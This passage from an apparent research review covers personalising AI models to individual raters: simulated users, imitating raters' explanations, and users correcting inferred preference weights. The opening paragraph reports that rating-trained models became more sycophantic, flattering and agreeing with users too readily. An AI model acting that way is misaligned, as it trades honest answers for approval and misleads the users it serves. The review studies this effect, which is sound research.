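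Training also amplified traits that people reward without necessarily asking for them. On a ten-point scale, an AI judge scored both trained models half a point higher for *sycophancy*, meaning flattering and agreeing with users too readily, and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend instead of a tool. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with these traits, even after Kirk and colleagues accounted for length. A model trained on ratings will learn such habits whether or not users would approve of them on reflection. Stated reasons could help here. If a user rates flattery highly but says they want honest criticism, the developer might do better to follow the statement, even though it predicts the user's ratings less well.

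Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographic details, stated values and description of an ideal AI model. The simulated users' overall preferences among the four models correlated with the real ones at 0.98 or more. The simulation was much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o picked a participant's favorite model 40.1% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations, and 32.3% of the time when it held its own conversations.

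The results for the real participants imply that always choosing the most popular model, the one with personal vectors, would have identified a person's favorite about a third of the time. This is a better baseline than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time, and the simulated conversations did no better than it. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite in 68.8% of cases, so there was plenty of room to do better.

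Tests with simulated users are also circular when researchers use them to evaluate the profiles those users follow. Suppose a person's profile lists a preference for short answers, but the person actually rewards long ones. A simulated user who follows the profile will praise a model for its short answers, so the profile will look accurate, and researchers can find the mistake only by checking the real person's choices.

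### Learning how a rater explains

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a rater's labels and explanations. They used VariErr and a second dataset in which people scored how closely two sentences are related in meaning. Each dataset had only four raters, but every rater had explained hundreds of labels.

The four VariErr raters had recognisable habits. Given a single label and explanation, a simple classifier identified the rater 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 explanations by the same rater, it was right 96% of the time. Averaging helps because it evens out differences in subject matter between items, which makes the rater's consistent habits easier to detect.

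Some of these habits are stylistic. For example, one rater wrote the longest explanations, and another used the most words such as "might" and "could". Other habits concern how a person approaches the task. When asked whether "He's a bad lot" implies that someone is dishonest, one rater answered that bad people can be either honest or dishonest. A rater who regularly looks for such gaps in an inference will choose "neutral" more often than one who accepts a likely inference. Explanations like this could help show why two raters disagree.

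To teach a model one rater's habits, Chen, Hong and colleagues first trained it on that person's labels and explanations. They then used DPO, with the target rater's explanation as the preferred response and another rater's explanation of the same item as the rejected one. In the VariErr pairs, both raters had given the same label, so the model could learn only from differences in their explanations. The table shows how often models based on Qwen3 predicted the target rater's label, and how often an AI judge matched the models' output to the correct rater out of four.

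| Method | Correct label, VariErr | Matched to the right rater, VariErr |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the rater | 47.2% | 23.7% |
| Written profile | 49.2% | 24.0% |
| 50 examples | 53.5% | 26.5% |
| Profile and 50 examples | 54.5% | 28.2% |
| Training on the rater's labels and explanations | 63.8% | 30.0% |
| Further training against other raters' explanations | 62.7% | 32.8% |

An AI model wrote the profile from 50 of the rater's labels and explanations, based on Sorensen and colleagues' idea. The profile barely helped by itself, and on the other dataset it slightly reduced the number of correct scores. The raw examples were more useful, so the profile must have left out information. Both language models in the main experiments were small, and much larger ones made better use of profiles and examples.

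In the last two rows, further training made the explanations more typical of the target rater, but label accuracy fell slightly. With a second language model, label accuracy did not change. Learning how a rater explains labels therefore did not help predict which labels they would give. The main comparison also has no model trained on the rater's labels alone, so the increase to 63.8% could come entirely from the labels.

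A convincing imitation of a rater's explanations would also be a poor guide to what caused the rater's choices. If a rater always cites accuracy but chooses by length, a model that has learned the rater's habits will cite accuracy too, and could produce thousands of explanations in the rater's style that repeat the same mistake.

### Letting raters correct the model's guesses

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) is the study closest to the test described at the start. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, nearly 900 people each made 20 choices between two options. The researchers had an AI model write reasons for choosing various options and condense them into ten named dimensions for each topic, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each dimension.

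In two of the three groups, participants saw three guesses after every choice about what it revealed, for example that they love emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each guess. The other could change it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The method treats these corrections as evidence about the weights and combines them with the choices by minimising

misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × (size of the weights)² + (μ/2) × (distance from the corrected guesses)²

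The λ term keeps all the weights small unless the choices support larger ones. The μ term pulls them towards what the person said. Suppose someone's choices alone suggest a weight of 0.2 for privacy, while their corrections suggest 0.8. Ignoring λ, the estimate would be 0.5 if both sources counted equally, and about 0.25 if the choices counted ten times as much. Statements therefore matter most when there are few choices. As expected, corrections helped most after the first few choices, and their advantage shrank as more choices came in.

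| Participants' task | Change in accuracy, dilemmas (percentage points) | Change in accuracy, films (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each guess | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change each guess on a five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The figures compare predictions of the same person's held-out choices with and without the corrections. Three of the four are reliable improvements, far larger than the 0.13 percentage points that participants' comments added in PRISM. The best results came from giving the corrections only a little influence, and the software gave them too much during the experiment.

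But Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the corrections with a model based only on the person's own choices. It had no data on which actions other people usually find ethical or which films they usually like. A pooled baseline like the one in the PRISM analysis would already reflect values that nearly everyone shares, so the gain over it could be smaller or zero.

Participants liked the corrected models even when the corrections did not help. In the film experiment, people who could keep or remove guesses clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, although it predicted their choices no better. Judged by user satisfaction alone, the method would have seemed successful. Satisfaction may still matter for other reasons. PRISM-X participants were much more comfortable with personalization based on what they had said or rated than with methods that infer their preferences without asking.

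AI responses may be a harder case than films. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derived 15 dimensions for AI responses, including conciseness, structure and depth. An AI model represented the meaning of each response as a set of numbers, and the 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation in those numbers. Ten dimensions captured about 15% for films or dilemmas. No participants tested the dimensions for AI responses.

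A direct test on AI responses would need many choices and explanations from each rater. Chen, Hong and colleagues note that few public datasets track individual raters over time, have different raters judge the same items, and include an explanation for each decision. Community Alignment, released in 2025, is one candidate because some of its raters explained their choices, but it would work only if enough of them explained several. LiteraryTaste has enough choices from each reader but no explanations.

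Researchers with suitable data could train one model on everyone's choices, a second that also receives each rater's earlier choices, and a third that also receives the rater's reasons for those choices. They should then replace those reasons with ones written by other raters who made the same choices on the same pairs. If the other raters' reasons improve predictions just as much, the benefit comes from better descriptions of the responses. If the rater's own reasons work better, they contain information about the rater that the earlier choices did not.
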